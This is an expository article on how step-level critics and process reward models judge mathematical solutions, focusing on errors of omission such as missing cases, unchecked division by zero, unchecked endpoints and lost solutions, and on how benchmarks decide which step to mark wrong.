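# Missing Cases and Errors of Omission in Step-by-Step Critique of Reasoning

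## What does a step-level critic do, and what is an error of omission?

A step-level critic is a language model that judges each step of a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem and normally written by another language model. Critics are useful because a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training checked model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. Checking the answer helps even less with proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key.

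Some faulty solutions contain no line that looks false. For example, the solver may have forgotten a case or divided by a quantity that might be zero. These are errors of omission, in which the solver leaves out something the argument needs. A critic that checks only what each step asserts can find nothing wrong and pass the faulty solution.

### Cutting a solution into steps

A step is one numbered piece of a solution, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. There is no agreed way to divide text into steps, so researchers have to choose one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. Zheng's team started from solutions with blank lines between paragraphs, but some models broke the text after every fragment and others hardly at all, so the team removed all the breaks and had a second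 model insert new ones at logical points. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, told the solving models to enclose each step in tags, which gave 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, or about nine per solution. The critic in Sun's (2026) *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* can also split a step further if it contains several inferences.

However a solution is divided into steps, the steps contain only the solution's text, so a case that the solver never thought of has no step number. Anyone who must mark one step as wrong then needs a convention for choosing which one, and this is a separate problem for labels that record only the first error.

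### Prompted critics and process reward models

The simplest critic is a general-purpose model instructed to review a solution and report what is wrong. In one *ProcessBench* problem, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then states the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrives at cos 28°. The right answer is 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from 2024, worked through the paragraphs in order, tried the identity on 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and named that paragraph as the earliest error. The critique is good, but it depended on the solution containing a statement the model could test.

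A process reward model is a critic trained to output a number for each step instead of a comment. Lightman's team paid people to label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a model to predict the label at the end of each step. The score of a whole solution is the product of its step probabilities, which represents the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one step drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06.

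That product includes a factor for each written step but none for a missing step. Omitting a doubtful case removes factors below one, so the score rises, other things equal. The model can penalize the omission only by lowering the score of a written step, most plausibly the conclusion.

The two kinds of critic are no longer clearly distinct. ThinkPRM, which Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present in *Process Reward Models That Think*, writes out its checking before it gives a verdict on each step. Trained on 8,000 step labels, it beat a conventional scoring model trained on the full set of human labels. Performance has improved quickly. *ProcessBench* reported average scores between 26.6 and 42.1 out of 100 for the five public process reward models it tested, against 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini with only a prompt. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*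 (2026) reports 85.2 for a small model that writes before it labels, trained on 3,200 solutions labeled only for their final outcome.

### What critics are for

Critics began as an aid to human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of texts, and the critiques helped human readers find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, while catching about as many real bugs. Results in mathematics are more mixed. *When LLMs Help* (2026), a case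 study in an undergraduate proof course, found that a model and the teaching assistants disagreed substantially on grades, though the model's comments could help the assistants with badly flawed submissions.

A critic can also filter what a human expert sees. Models now produce candidate proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so the critic in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) discards the candidates it finds faulty and passes on the rest.

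A critic can also choose among solutions, which is usually called best-of-N selection. A model writes many attempts at the same problem, the critic scores them, and the highest-scoring attempt is chosen. With 100 attempts per problem on recent school and competition exams, Lightman's process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

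The third use is as a reward in training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has fatal errors or critical gaps. They then trained a proof-writing model to earn high scores from the critic. With a large amount of computation, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A critique can also go directly back to the solver as a list of repairs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, repeated this critique and repair with three models, accepted a solution only after it passed the critic five times, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

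The effect of a missed omission depends on how the critic is used. A human evaluator may still notice the gap. In best-of-N selection, an incomplete proof can be chosen over a complete one that contains a visible slip. Missed omissions seem most harmful in training, because a critic that overlooks missing cases would reward the proof writer for skipping the hard ones.

### Omission, commission and the unsupported claim

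A student solving the equation x² = 3x writes "x = 4". Substituting gives 16 on the left and 12 on the right, so the claim is false. This is an error of commission, a fault in something the student wrote.

Another student divides both sides by x, gets x = 3, and stops. The value is right, since 9 = 9, and the division is valid for every x except 0. But x = 0 also solves the equation, and the student has lost that solution. The student needed one more line to consider the case x = 0 and check that it works.

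The second student's "x = 3" is false if read as the complete answer, but a proof of a true theorem can omit a case without containing any false statement. Suppose someone sets out to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and treats only even n. Every line is true, including the last, but together they don't prove the theorem, and checking each line for falsehood won't reveal the gap.

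The clearest working definition of an error of omission comes from outside mathematics. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested critics on clinical notes, the written records of consultations between doctors and patients. They created errors of omission by removing a fact from a sound note, and errors of commission by adding or altering one. They observe that an omission leaves no text to point to.

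An unsupported assertion differs from a missing case because the claim is on the page. If the parity proof ends with "the odd case is similar", a critic can quote that claim and ask for the missing argument. Huang and Yang's critic labels a step a "justification gap" when its conclusion may be right but its argument is incomplete, and separates these gaps from "critical errors" such as a miscalculation. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the critic to look for such gaps by their wording, such as "it is clear that", or "by induction" with no induction. Missing cases appear in a different prompt, on a list of repairs that a proof might need. This separation makes sense, because a case that the proof never mentions leaves no wording to look for.

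Benchmarks often group unsupported claims with true omissions. The *ProcessBench* guidelines, for example, put missing conditions and missing justifications together under "completeness errors", so a figure for incompleteness may include both.

Not everything an author leaves out is a fault. Proofs in ordinary language skip routine algebra to stay readable. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has its critic separate a "genuine gap", which would take a substantive new argument to close, from an "acceptable elision", where the missing work is routine or obvious to an expert. The boundary depends on the reader. Sun's critic, which must spell out the grounds for each step, rejected all ten invalid proofs in a set of 21 but also failed to verify three of the valid ones. One of those three relied on a property that specialists in the field take for granted, which the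 critic would not assume. The set is too small to give reliable rates, but the trade-off is real, because a critic that requires every detail will also reject good work.

### Measuring a critic

Two rates measure that trade-off. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of faulty items that it rejects. "Positive" here means correct, unlike in medical testing, where a positive result usually indicates a problem. When the items are whole solutions, TNR is the detection rate and 1 − TPR is the false alarm rate.

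Benchmark makers usually combine the two into a balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2·TPR·TNR / (TPR + TNR)

This score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps a critic accepts and the share of faulty steps it rejects (the true negative rate, or TNR). The usual F1 score in machine learning uses precision instead of TNR. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller rate, so a critic cannot score well by accepting nearly every step. In tests by Pandit's team, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, accepted 98.24% of the correct steps but rejected only 14.10% of the faulty ones, which gives a score of 2 × 0.9824 × 0.1410 / 1.1234, or about 25%.

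| Critic, judging single steps | TPR | TNR | Plain average | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.24 | 14.10 | 56.17 | 24.66 |
| GPT-5 | 94.35 | 78.72 | 86.53 | 85.83 |

Simple accuracy would have made GPT-4.1 look mediocre instead of useless. It got about 63% of its verdicts right on the benchmark's 1,080 correct steps and 780 faulty ones, but accepting every step would have scored 58%.

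A critic's score also depends on what is counted. GPT-5 scored 85.83 on single steps and 89.52 on whole solutions, where rejecting a faulty solution counts as a success even if the critic objects to the wrong step. It scored 69.72 when asked for the exact position of the first error.

Balanced F1 weighs the TPR and TNR equally, which a user may not want. Nie and colleagues consider losing a rare valid proof the worse mistake, so they fix the TPR at a high level and then try to raise the TNR. If a fraction p of the candidates is valid, an expert reads on average 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p·TPR) candidates for each valid one that survives the critic. On a set of Putnam problems, with at most 5% of valid solutions lost, a critic that took repeated votes on each solution reached a TNR of 38.4%. Nie and colleagues' method, which first proposes specific errors and then checks each one, reached 70.4%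 with the same underlying model. If one candidate in ten is valid and the critic keeps 95% of those, this improvement reduces the expert's reading from 6.8 candidates per valid proof to 3.8.

None of these measures distinguishes omissions from commissions. Zheng and colleagues did not require their annotators to record the type of error, so the published *ProcessBench* scores pool all types. If the error were an omission in one of every five faulty solutions on a benchmark, a critic that caught every commission, missed every omission and accepted 95% of sound solutions would have a TNR of 80% and a balanced F1 of 87.

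## How do missing cases, unchecked conditions and lost solutions break an argument?

Many steps in mathematics are valid only under certain conditions. A solver may split a claim into cases only if the cases cover every possibility, and may divide by a number only if it isn't zero. Solvers often don't write down a check when it is easy, so a solution that skips the check can look exactly like one whose author did it mentally. Five such conditions come up constantly, from school algebra to research.

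### Case splits with a case missing

To prove a claim P from hypotheses H by splitting into cases C₁, …, Cₖ, a solver has to establish two things:

- H implies "C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₖ", so that the split is exhaustive.
- In each case Cᵢ, the hypotheses imply P.

The arguments for each case take up most of a written proof. The proof often omits the "or" statement, because readers supply it when the split is familiar, such as even and odd.

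Suppose a solver wants to show that n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3. If n leaves remainder 0 on division by 3, then n² + n + 1 leaves remainder 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. If n leaves remainder 2, the sum is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which also leaves remainder 1. The solver stops there, calling the claim proved. Both calculations are right, but n can also leave remainder 1, and then the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is divisible by 3. The claim fails, for example, at n = 1, which gives 3, and at n = 4, which gives 21. The proof can't be repaired without changing the claim to say that n² + n + 1 is divisible by 3 exactly when n leaves remainder 1.

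Now suppose the claim is that n² always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The solver checks remainder 0, which gives 0, and remainder 1, which gives 1, but forgets remainder 2. The missing case gives 4, which leaves remainder 1, so the claim is true and one more line completes the proof. Each solver wrote two correct calculations and skipped one. Rereading their work won't show a critic which omission is harmless and which is disastrous, so the critic has to do the missing calculation.

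A case can also disappear before the proof begins. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that models made in university-level proofs. In one example, a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M, so its proof covered only large positive x and omitted the case x → −∞. Kong's team classified this as misreading the problem. A separate category, "incomplete argument", covers proofs that omit a necessary case, a boundary condition or a key derivation, or that stop too early.

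Counts of missing cases therefore depend on how errors are classified. Incomplete arguments made up only 1 of 94 failed proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and 10 of 177 by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) gave four models 34 proof tasks about route-planning algorithms for robots, under eight combinations of hints and instructions. Each combination produced between 17 and 37 "missing edge cases", compared with 123 to 172 unsupported inferences. A model did the initial error analysis and researchers checked it, so the count leaves out any missing case that both overlooked.

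### Maxima at the boundary

A solver looks for the maximum of f(x) = x³ − 3x on the interval from −2 to 3. The derivative, 3x² − 3, is zero at x = −1 and x = 1, where f takes the values 2 and −2. The solver answers 2, but the maximum is f(3) = 27 − 9 = 18, at an endpoint the solver didn't check.

The solver relied on a true theorem: at a maximum inside the interval, the derivative is zero if it exists. The theorem doesn't apply at the ends, where a function can reach its highest value while still climbing. A complete list of candidates includes the interior points where the derivative is zero, any interior points where it doesn't exist, and the two endpoints. The repair is to compare all the values:

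| x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 18 |

If the interval ran from −2 to 1.5 instead, the answer 2 would be correct, since f(1.5) is −1.125. The solver could write the same lines and get full marks from a grader using an answer key, without having proved anything about the endpoints.

Comparing candidates also works only if a maximum exists. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always has one. On the entire real line, x³ − 3x has none because it grows without limit, yet a solver who looks only at stationary points still gets 2 as the maximum. An old joke proof makes the same mistake. Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be larger than N, which is impossible. So the largest whole number is 1. The reasoning correctly shows that no number other than 1 could be the largest, and omits only the proof that a largest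 number exists.

A model made this mistake on one task in the set that Kong's team annotated. The task was to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the smallest perimeter. The model showed that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and so be a circle, then concluded that the circle is shortest without proving that a shortest curve exists. The expert reviewer marked the concluding step as a fatal error. A search for counterexamples would not have exposed the gap, because the theorem is true.

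### Division by something that might be zero

The student who divided x² = 3x by x and lost the solution x = 0 misused the cancellation rule. The rule that ab = ac implies b = c holds only when a is not zero. Without that condition, the correct conclusion is "a = 0 or b = c". Dividing by a drops the case a = 0, so a division is often a case split with one case missing. The usual repair is to factor x² − 3x = 0 into x(x − 3) = 0, which gives x = 0 or x = 3.

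Dividing by zero can turn a true equation into a false one, which is worse than losing a solution. Let a = b = 1. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², which factors as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b, which is zero because a = b, leaves a + b = b, or 2 = 1.

With functions, the condition is easier to get wrong. In *FE solution too simple* (2025), a discussion on the Art of Problem Solving forum, a solver looks for every function f on the real numbers with

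f(f(x) + y) = f(x² − y) + 4f(x)y.

Substituting y = −f(x) and y = x² and adding the results gives f(x)² = f(x)·x². The solver notes that the zero function is a solution, sets it aside, and divides by f(x) to get f(x) = x². But other functions can still be zero at some points. Another member points this out and tells the solver to prove first that f(x) = 0 only at x = 0.

The repair takes more work than the division did. Suppose f(a) = 0 for some a other than 0. Putting x = a into the original equation gives f(y) = f(a² − y) for every y. If f is nonzero at some b, then f(b) = b², and f(a² − b) has the same nonzero value, so (a² − b)² = b². Since a isn't zero, this forces b = a²/2. So f is zero everywhere except perhaps at that one point. Repeating the argument from another zero of f with a different square puts the only possible exception at a different point, so there is no exception and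 f is zero everywhere. The solver's two answers were therefore right, but the solver never gave this argument.

Other steps have side conditions too, and leaving one unchecked can add a false solution. *The OTIS Excerpts* (Chen, 2019), a book of training notes for mathematics olympiads, gives the equation √(x + 7) = x + 1. Squaring both sides leads to x² + x − 6 = 0, so x = 2 or x = −3. But at x = −3 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2. Squaring is reversible only when the two sides have the same sign, so a solver who doesn't check the answers will wrongly accept x = −3.

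Theorems also have side conditions, which are their hypotheses. Yang and colleagues found that models often applied a lemma they were given without checking its preconditions. One standard argument about delivery routes shortens a tour by skipping places it has already visited. This is guaranteed not to add cost only if the direct path between two places never costs more than a detour. If that condition doesn't hold, the proof's final bound may fail even though the arithmetic is correct.

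### "Without loss of generality"

Mathematicians often assume something "without loss of generality", meaning that proving a special case is enough to prove the whole claim. Harrison (2009), in *Without Loss of Generality*, examined what justifies the phrase, to make such arguments work in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

Harrison's opening example is Schur's inequality. For nonnegative numbers a, b, c and a whole number k ≥ 0,

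aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

A typical proof begins by assuming a ≤ b ≤ c. Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, but reordering the letters only rearranges the terms of the sum, so a proof for one order covers the other five.

The general condition uses a group of transformations. This is a collection of changes, such as all reorderings of three letters, that includes doing nothing, contains the reverse of each change, and contains the result of making one change after another. The orbit of an object is the set of everything that the group can turn it into. A solver who wants to prove a claim for every object may look only at a restricted set if two conditions hold:

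- *Invariance*: a transformation never changes whether the claim is true. The claim holds for x exactly when it holds for the transformed x.
- *Coverage*: every orbit contains at least one member of the restricted set.

The justification is that, for any x, coverage guarantees a transformation that moves x into the restricted set, where the solver has proved the claim. By invariance, the claim then holds for x too.

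Schur's inequality meets both conditions, since sorting takes any three numbers to an ascending triple and leaves the sum unchanged. The group can also be infinite. In geometry, a solver may place one point of a triangle at the origin because sliding the whole figure can take any point there without changing angles or lengths. Proving invariance may still be laborious. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas to show formally that some symmetries preserved all the relevant structures.

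Someone claims that (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) ≤ 0 for all real numbers and assumes a ≥ b ≥ c without loss of generality. Then a − b and b − c are at least 0 and c − a is at most 0, so the product is at most 0. But the assumption excludes (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3), where the product is (−1)(−1)(2) = 2.

The expression has only part of the symmetry the solver used. Rotating the letters, so that a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a, only reorders the three factors, but swapping a and b reverses the sign of the product. A group containing only rotations therefore satisfies invariance but not coverage, because rotating (1, 2, 3) gives (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), and none of these is in descending order. Using all six reorderings would provide coverage, but the sign change would then break invariance.

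Rotation does justify the weaker assumption that a is the largest of the three. That leaves two orders to check, a ≥ b ≥ c and a ≥ c ≥ b. In the second order, two of the factors are zero or negative, so the product is at least 0, and the solver finds that the claim is false.

The same careless assumption can also lead to a true result. For positive numbers,

a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a.

The right side stays the same when the letters are rotated, but can change when two are swapped, so assuming a ≥ b ≥ c again covers only half the possibilities. The left side minus the right side equals (a² − c²)(a − b) + (b² − c²)(b − c). In the half the solver considered, all four factors are at least 0, so the difference is too. When a ≥ c ≥ b, the last two factors are both zero or negative, so their product is still at least 0. This second check of signs is enough to cover the missing case, so the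 inequality is true. Chen warns students about a related mistake with Muirhead's inequality, which concerns sums over every ordering of the letters and does not by itself prove this result.

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "without loss of generality" alone what the writer has checked. Harrison notes that writers sometimes use it to appeal to a general principle, sometimes seem to mean that the other proofs are similar, and occasionally only excuse a case that is trivial for some other reason. Proof assistants remove the ambiguity by requiring the argument that a solver can leave out in ordinary prose. In Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, the "wlog" command creates an extra goal, which is to reduce the case where the assumption fails to the case where it holds. *Wlog* (Unruh, 2025) introduced a command with a similar requirement for Isabelle, another proof assistant.

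### Lost solutions

Suppose a solver must find every function f on the real numbers with f(x)² = x² for all x. The solver takes square roots, gets f(x) = x or f(x) = −x, and gives those two functions as the answer. The function |x| also works, since |x|² = x², and so does the function that equals x at whole numbers and −x everywhere else.

The equation allows a choice of sign at each x separately, while the solver assumed a single choice for all x. In symbols, the solver proved

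for every x, (f(x) = x or f(x) = −x)

and then used

(for every x, f(x) = x) or (for every x, f(x) = −x).

If the domain contained only the numbers 1 and 2, four functions would satisfy f(x)² = x², and the solver would have found two of them. With ten nonzero numbers, there would be 1,024 functions, and the solver would still have found only two. Olympiad competitors call this error the pointwise trap.

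Chen shows the trap in the harder problem of finding every f with f(f(x)² + f(y)) = x·f(x) + y. After some work, the solver reaches f(x)² = x². This time the solver can rule out the mixed functions. Suppose f(a) = a and f(b) = −b, with a and b both nonzero. Substituting x = a and y = b gives f(a² − b) = a² + b. But f(a² − b) must be either a² − b or b − a². The first would make b zero and the second would make a zero, contradicting the assumption that both are nonzero. So the only solutions are f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, and a solver who falls into the trap gets the right answer without proving that there are no others.

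A problem that says "find all" always asks for two proofs: each proposed answer works, and nothing else does. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls these properties correctness and completeness. If C is the set of proposed answers and P(x) means that x solves the problem, then:

- correctness: for every c in C, P(c) holds
- completeness: for every x, if P(x) holds then x is in C

Neither implies the other, as the possible answers to x² = 3x show.

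| Proposed answer | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} | yes | yes |
| {3} | yes | no |
| {0, 3, 4} | no | yes |
| {3, 4} | no | no |

Substituting an answer back into a problem shows whether that answer is correct, but not whether other solutions are missing. In one of Yin's experiments, a system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. The check passed because it tested only 2, which is a solution. An empty set of answers would also pass, since it contains no wrong ones. For some kinds of problem, software can compute the full solution set or test whether a case split is exhaustive.

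Solvers can also omit the check that the remaining candidates work. Chen gives a competition problem that asks for every positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ + 12ⁿ + 2011ⁿ is a perfect square. For odd n above 1, the sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and for even n it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Squares never leave those remainders, so only n = 1 is possible, and it works because 2 + 12 + 2011 = 2025 = 45². If 2011 is replaced with 2023, the same argument rules out every n above 1, but at n = 1 the sum is 2037, which isn't a square, so there are no solutions. A solver who skips the calculation at n = 1 would give the same argument for both problems, even though their answers differ.

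Problems that ask for a maximum or minimum have the same structure. The solver must prove a bound and then show that something attains it. In a problem from the 2010 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), 2,010 positive numbers satisfy aᵢaⱼ ≤ i + j for every pair i < j, and the task is to find the largest possible product of all of them. Chen presents three short "solutions". The first pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, which bounds the product by 2011¹⁰⁰⁵. Another multiplies all the inequalities together and takes a root. The third pairs neighbours, which gives 3 × 7 × 11 × … × 4019. All three bounds are valid, but they are different, so at most one can be the maximum. The bound from neighbouring pairs is the right answer, but the solution doesn't show this because it omits the hard part of the problem, which is constructing numbers that attain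 the bound.

### False results, unproved results and grading

In any kind of omission, the missing piece could have shown that the result is false, as with n² + n + 1 at remainder 1, or confirmed it, as with n² at remainder 2. The type of problem affects which is more likely. The statement in a "prove that" problem is normally true, so a missing case leaves a true statement unproved. In a "find" problem, the solver has to produce the answer, and a missing case can make it wrong.

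Competition graders mostly ask how much of the argument is missing. Chen describes the seven-point scale of the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad roughly as follows:

| Score | Solution |
|---|---|
| 7 | solved |
| 6 | tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | small gap or mistake that isn't central |
| 2 | lots of genuine progress |
| 1 | significant, non-trivial progress |
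| 0 | busy work or special cases |

Graders deduct points from 7 if a solution has all the main ideas, and add points up from 0 if it lacks at least one. A solver who misses a routine case has left a small gap and can lose two points, but one who misses the case containing the main difficulty has proved only special cases and can lose nearly all 7. By that standard, the solver who found the correct bound in the 2010 problem but no numbers attaining it would probably earn very little, despite having the right answer.

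British graders use a similar approach. According to UKMT's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers' report* (2025), many olympiad mark schemes make it impossible to score 5 out of 10 because they are designed to follow the problem's logical structure. Graders sometimes forgive a missing case altogether. For a problem about mathematicians falling asleep and waking up, the *Round 1 Grading Rubric* for the 2024–25 USA Mathematical Talent Search (USAMTS) told graders not to deduct points from students who ignored the possibility that two mathematicians wake at the same moment.

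Kong and colleagues drew a comparable line when they had experts label proofs for critics. The experts separated fatal errors, which stop a proof from establishing its conclusion, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction or a little extra justification can fix. Fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A proof can be fatally flawed even if its theorem is true, as the proof about the circle was. The labels are stricter than olympiad marks in one respect, because a proof counts as fully correct only if it has no errors of either kind. A solution worth 6 out of 7 in a competition could therefore count as incorrect.

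Graders also have to decide which omissions are ordinary brevity. Chen tells students to write enough that someone who hadn't solved the problem couldn't plausibly have written the same thing. A proof that n² leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3 fails that test if it omits the case where n leaves remainder 2, because a student who forgot the case would hand in the same page as one who checked it mentally.

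## Which step should be marked wrong when something is missing?

Many benchmarks for critics label a faulty solution with a single number, the position of its first wrong step. That position is usually easy to identify for a miscalculation, but when a case is missing, annotators have to decide whether any written step is wrong and, if so, which one.

### Every omission breaks an inference

Suppose a solution consists of steps s₁, …, sₙ, the last step states the theorem, and every step follows from the hypotheses and the earlier steps. If the hypotheses are true, then s₁ is true, so s₂ is true, and so on up to the theorem. The solution therefore proves the theorem and has no gap. So if a solution ends with the theorem but doesn't prove it, at least one step doesn't follow from the hypotheses and the earlier steps.

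For this argument, a step "follows" only if a reader can get it from earlier steps by an accepted rule, a known theorem or a routine calculation. It isn't enough that the step must be true if the earlier ones are, because then every true theorem would follow immediately from its hypotheses, and a one-line proof that only restated the theorem would contain no wrong step.

A solver who forgets a case hasn't shown that the cases cover every possibility. The inference from those cases to the claim is therefore invalid, even if the claim is true. Solvers usually make this inference in the step that combines the cases.

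Which step is wrong can depend on how the solver words the argument. If a solver goes straight from x² = 3x to x = 3, the invalid step is the division by x. If the solver instead writes "if x is not 0, then x = 3", that step is valid, and the error comes only when they give 3 as the complete answer.

The argument has one exception, a solution that never states the theorem. Suppose someone tries to prove that n² + n is always even and ends with "so n² + n is even for every even n". Each step follows from the ones before, and the invalid inference, from even n to all n, is never written down.

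A critic that finds no wrong step in an incomplete proof may therefore be right about every sentence and wrong about the argument.

### Where the mark could go

Take the claim that n² always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and a solution that forgets remainder 2:

1. Consider the remainder when n is divided by 3.
2. If it is 0, then n = 3k and n² = 9k², which leaves remainder 0.
3. If it is 1, then n = 3k + 1 and n² = 9k² + 6k + 1, which leaves remainder 1.
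4. So n² always leaves remainder 0 or 1.

By the argument above, step 4 is the wrong one, because it draws a conclusion about every n from two cases out of three. But an annotator could also defend marking step 1, where the solver set up the split and should have listed the possibilities, or step 3, because the missing case belongs directly after it.

Small changes in wording can change which step is marked wrong. If step 1 were "n leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3", it would be false, and the error would clearly be one of commission at step 1 instead of an omission. "There are two cases" is harder to judge, because it is false if it counts the possibilities but harmless if it only announces what comes next. If the solver adds a fifth step, "This completes the proof", an annotator whose rule is to mark the last step will mark that one, although the invalid inference is still in step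 4.

### Rules for annotators

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Each solution is labeled with the number of its earliest wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, but they don't specify in their definition which step to mark when a whole case is missing, so each annotator has to choose.

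That matters because the team kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer. Three experts labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. Experts disagreed more about faulty solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the correct ones but only 47.8% of the faulty ones.

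Zheng's team doesn't report discards by type of error, but omissions could easily be overrepresented among them. Suppose all five experts notice the missing remainder, and each is equally likely to mark step 1, step 3 or step 4. The votes would split two, two and one in 90 of the 243 possible outcomes, so the team would discard 37% of such solutions even though the experts agreed on the fault. If "no error" were a fourth equally likely answer, the share would rise to 59%.

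The team also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no step the experts considered wrong. These made up less than 1%, mostly on olympiad-level problems. If the reference answer was right, such a solution must contain an invalid inference that the experts missed, which may well be a lost solution or a forgotten case. So the filter may have removed a few of the omissions that are hardest to see.

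Lightman and colleagues had given their labelers an explicit rule. The instructions for the second phase of their dataset, PRM800K, treat the line announcing the answer as a step of its own. If the solver has made no mistake by then, the labeler checks whether the solution is complete and marks the answer line as bad if it isn't. The instructions illustrate this with x² + x = 0:

| Step | Label |
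|---|---|
| Factor the left side, giving x(x + 1) = 0 | good |
| Assuming x ≠ 0, cancel x, which leaves x + 1 = 0 | good, or perhaps okay |
| Answer: x = −1 | bad, because the solver never considered x = 0 |

The division is acceptable because the solver states its condition. The same rule covers proofs. If the task is to show that the solutions are integers, and a solver treats only x = −1 and then writes "QED", the labeler marks that line bad, even though the claim is true. If the solver adds that 0 is also an integer, the line is good. Treating "QED" as a step also handles solutions that stop early, because the labeler then has a written claim of completeness to reject.

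The step that contains an unsupported claim is the one marked wrong. Labelers were told to mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it, since this meant the solver hadn't explained it well enough.

*Hard2Verify* has the most detailed rule for missing cases. Pandit and colleagues concede that when the main proof misses a case, there is "no concrete step to mark as incorrect", so annotators mark the conclusion (the last step) and explain why. If the case is missing from the derivation of an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it.

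The guideline's example is a proof about all real numbers, split into positive and negative numbers. For the positive numbers, the solver proves the claim only for integers. Annotators should mark the step that concludes the positive case as wrong, along with any later step that relies on it. The split also leaves out zero, which the guideline doesn't mention. Under the same rule, annotators would mark the last step wrong for omitting zero, but it is already wrong because it relies on the positive case, so the labels would be the same even if the solver had included zero.

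Pandit's annotators treat a case that the solver mentions but doesn't prove differently from one the solver leaves out. If a step says that case 2 follows by a similar argument, they check whether the argument for case 1 carries over. In the remainder proof it roughly does, since (3k + 2)² = 9k² + 12k + 4 leaves remainder 1. So a solver who writes "remainder 2 is similar" could pass, while one who writes nothing has the last step marked wrong. Both have proved equally little about remainder 2, but the first has at least shown awareness of the case.

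The benchmark doesn't give critics these rules. Its prompt for finding the first wrong step defines a wrong step as one with mathematical errors, logical inconsistencies or reliance on an earlier error, and gives no instruction for missing cases. The prompt for labeling every step counts a step as correct if its content is correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. A true conclusion after an incomplete case split meets that description, so a critic could follow the prompt and still disagree with the annotators. *ProcessBench*'s prompt only asks for the paragraph with the earliest error.

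Conventions also differ on unjustified steps that happen to be true. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a critic with help from the proof assistant Lean, marks the first step that the solver hasn't justified, whether or not the gap affects the solution's validity. A critic trained this way should object earlier than *ProcessBench*'s annotators. At three successive points in training, the number of objections it made before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The difference in convention could produce these early objections, but so could a critic that had started objecting too readily, and the count doesn't show which is the cause.

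### One critic, several scores

The choice of convention affects a critic's score. In an invented example, ten proofs each miss one case, and the benchmark marks the last step of each as wrong. A critic correctly names the missing case in all ten, but it points to the last step in only four and to the start of the case split in the other six. Its score by position is 40%.

| What earns credit | Score |
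|---|---|
| Same position, with the last step as the label | 40% |
| Same position, with the opening of the split as the label | 60% |
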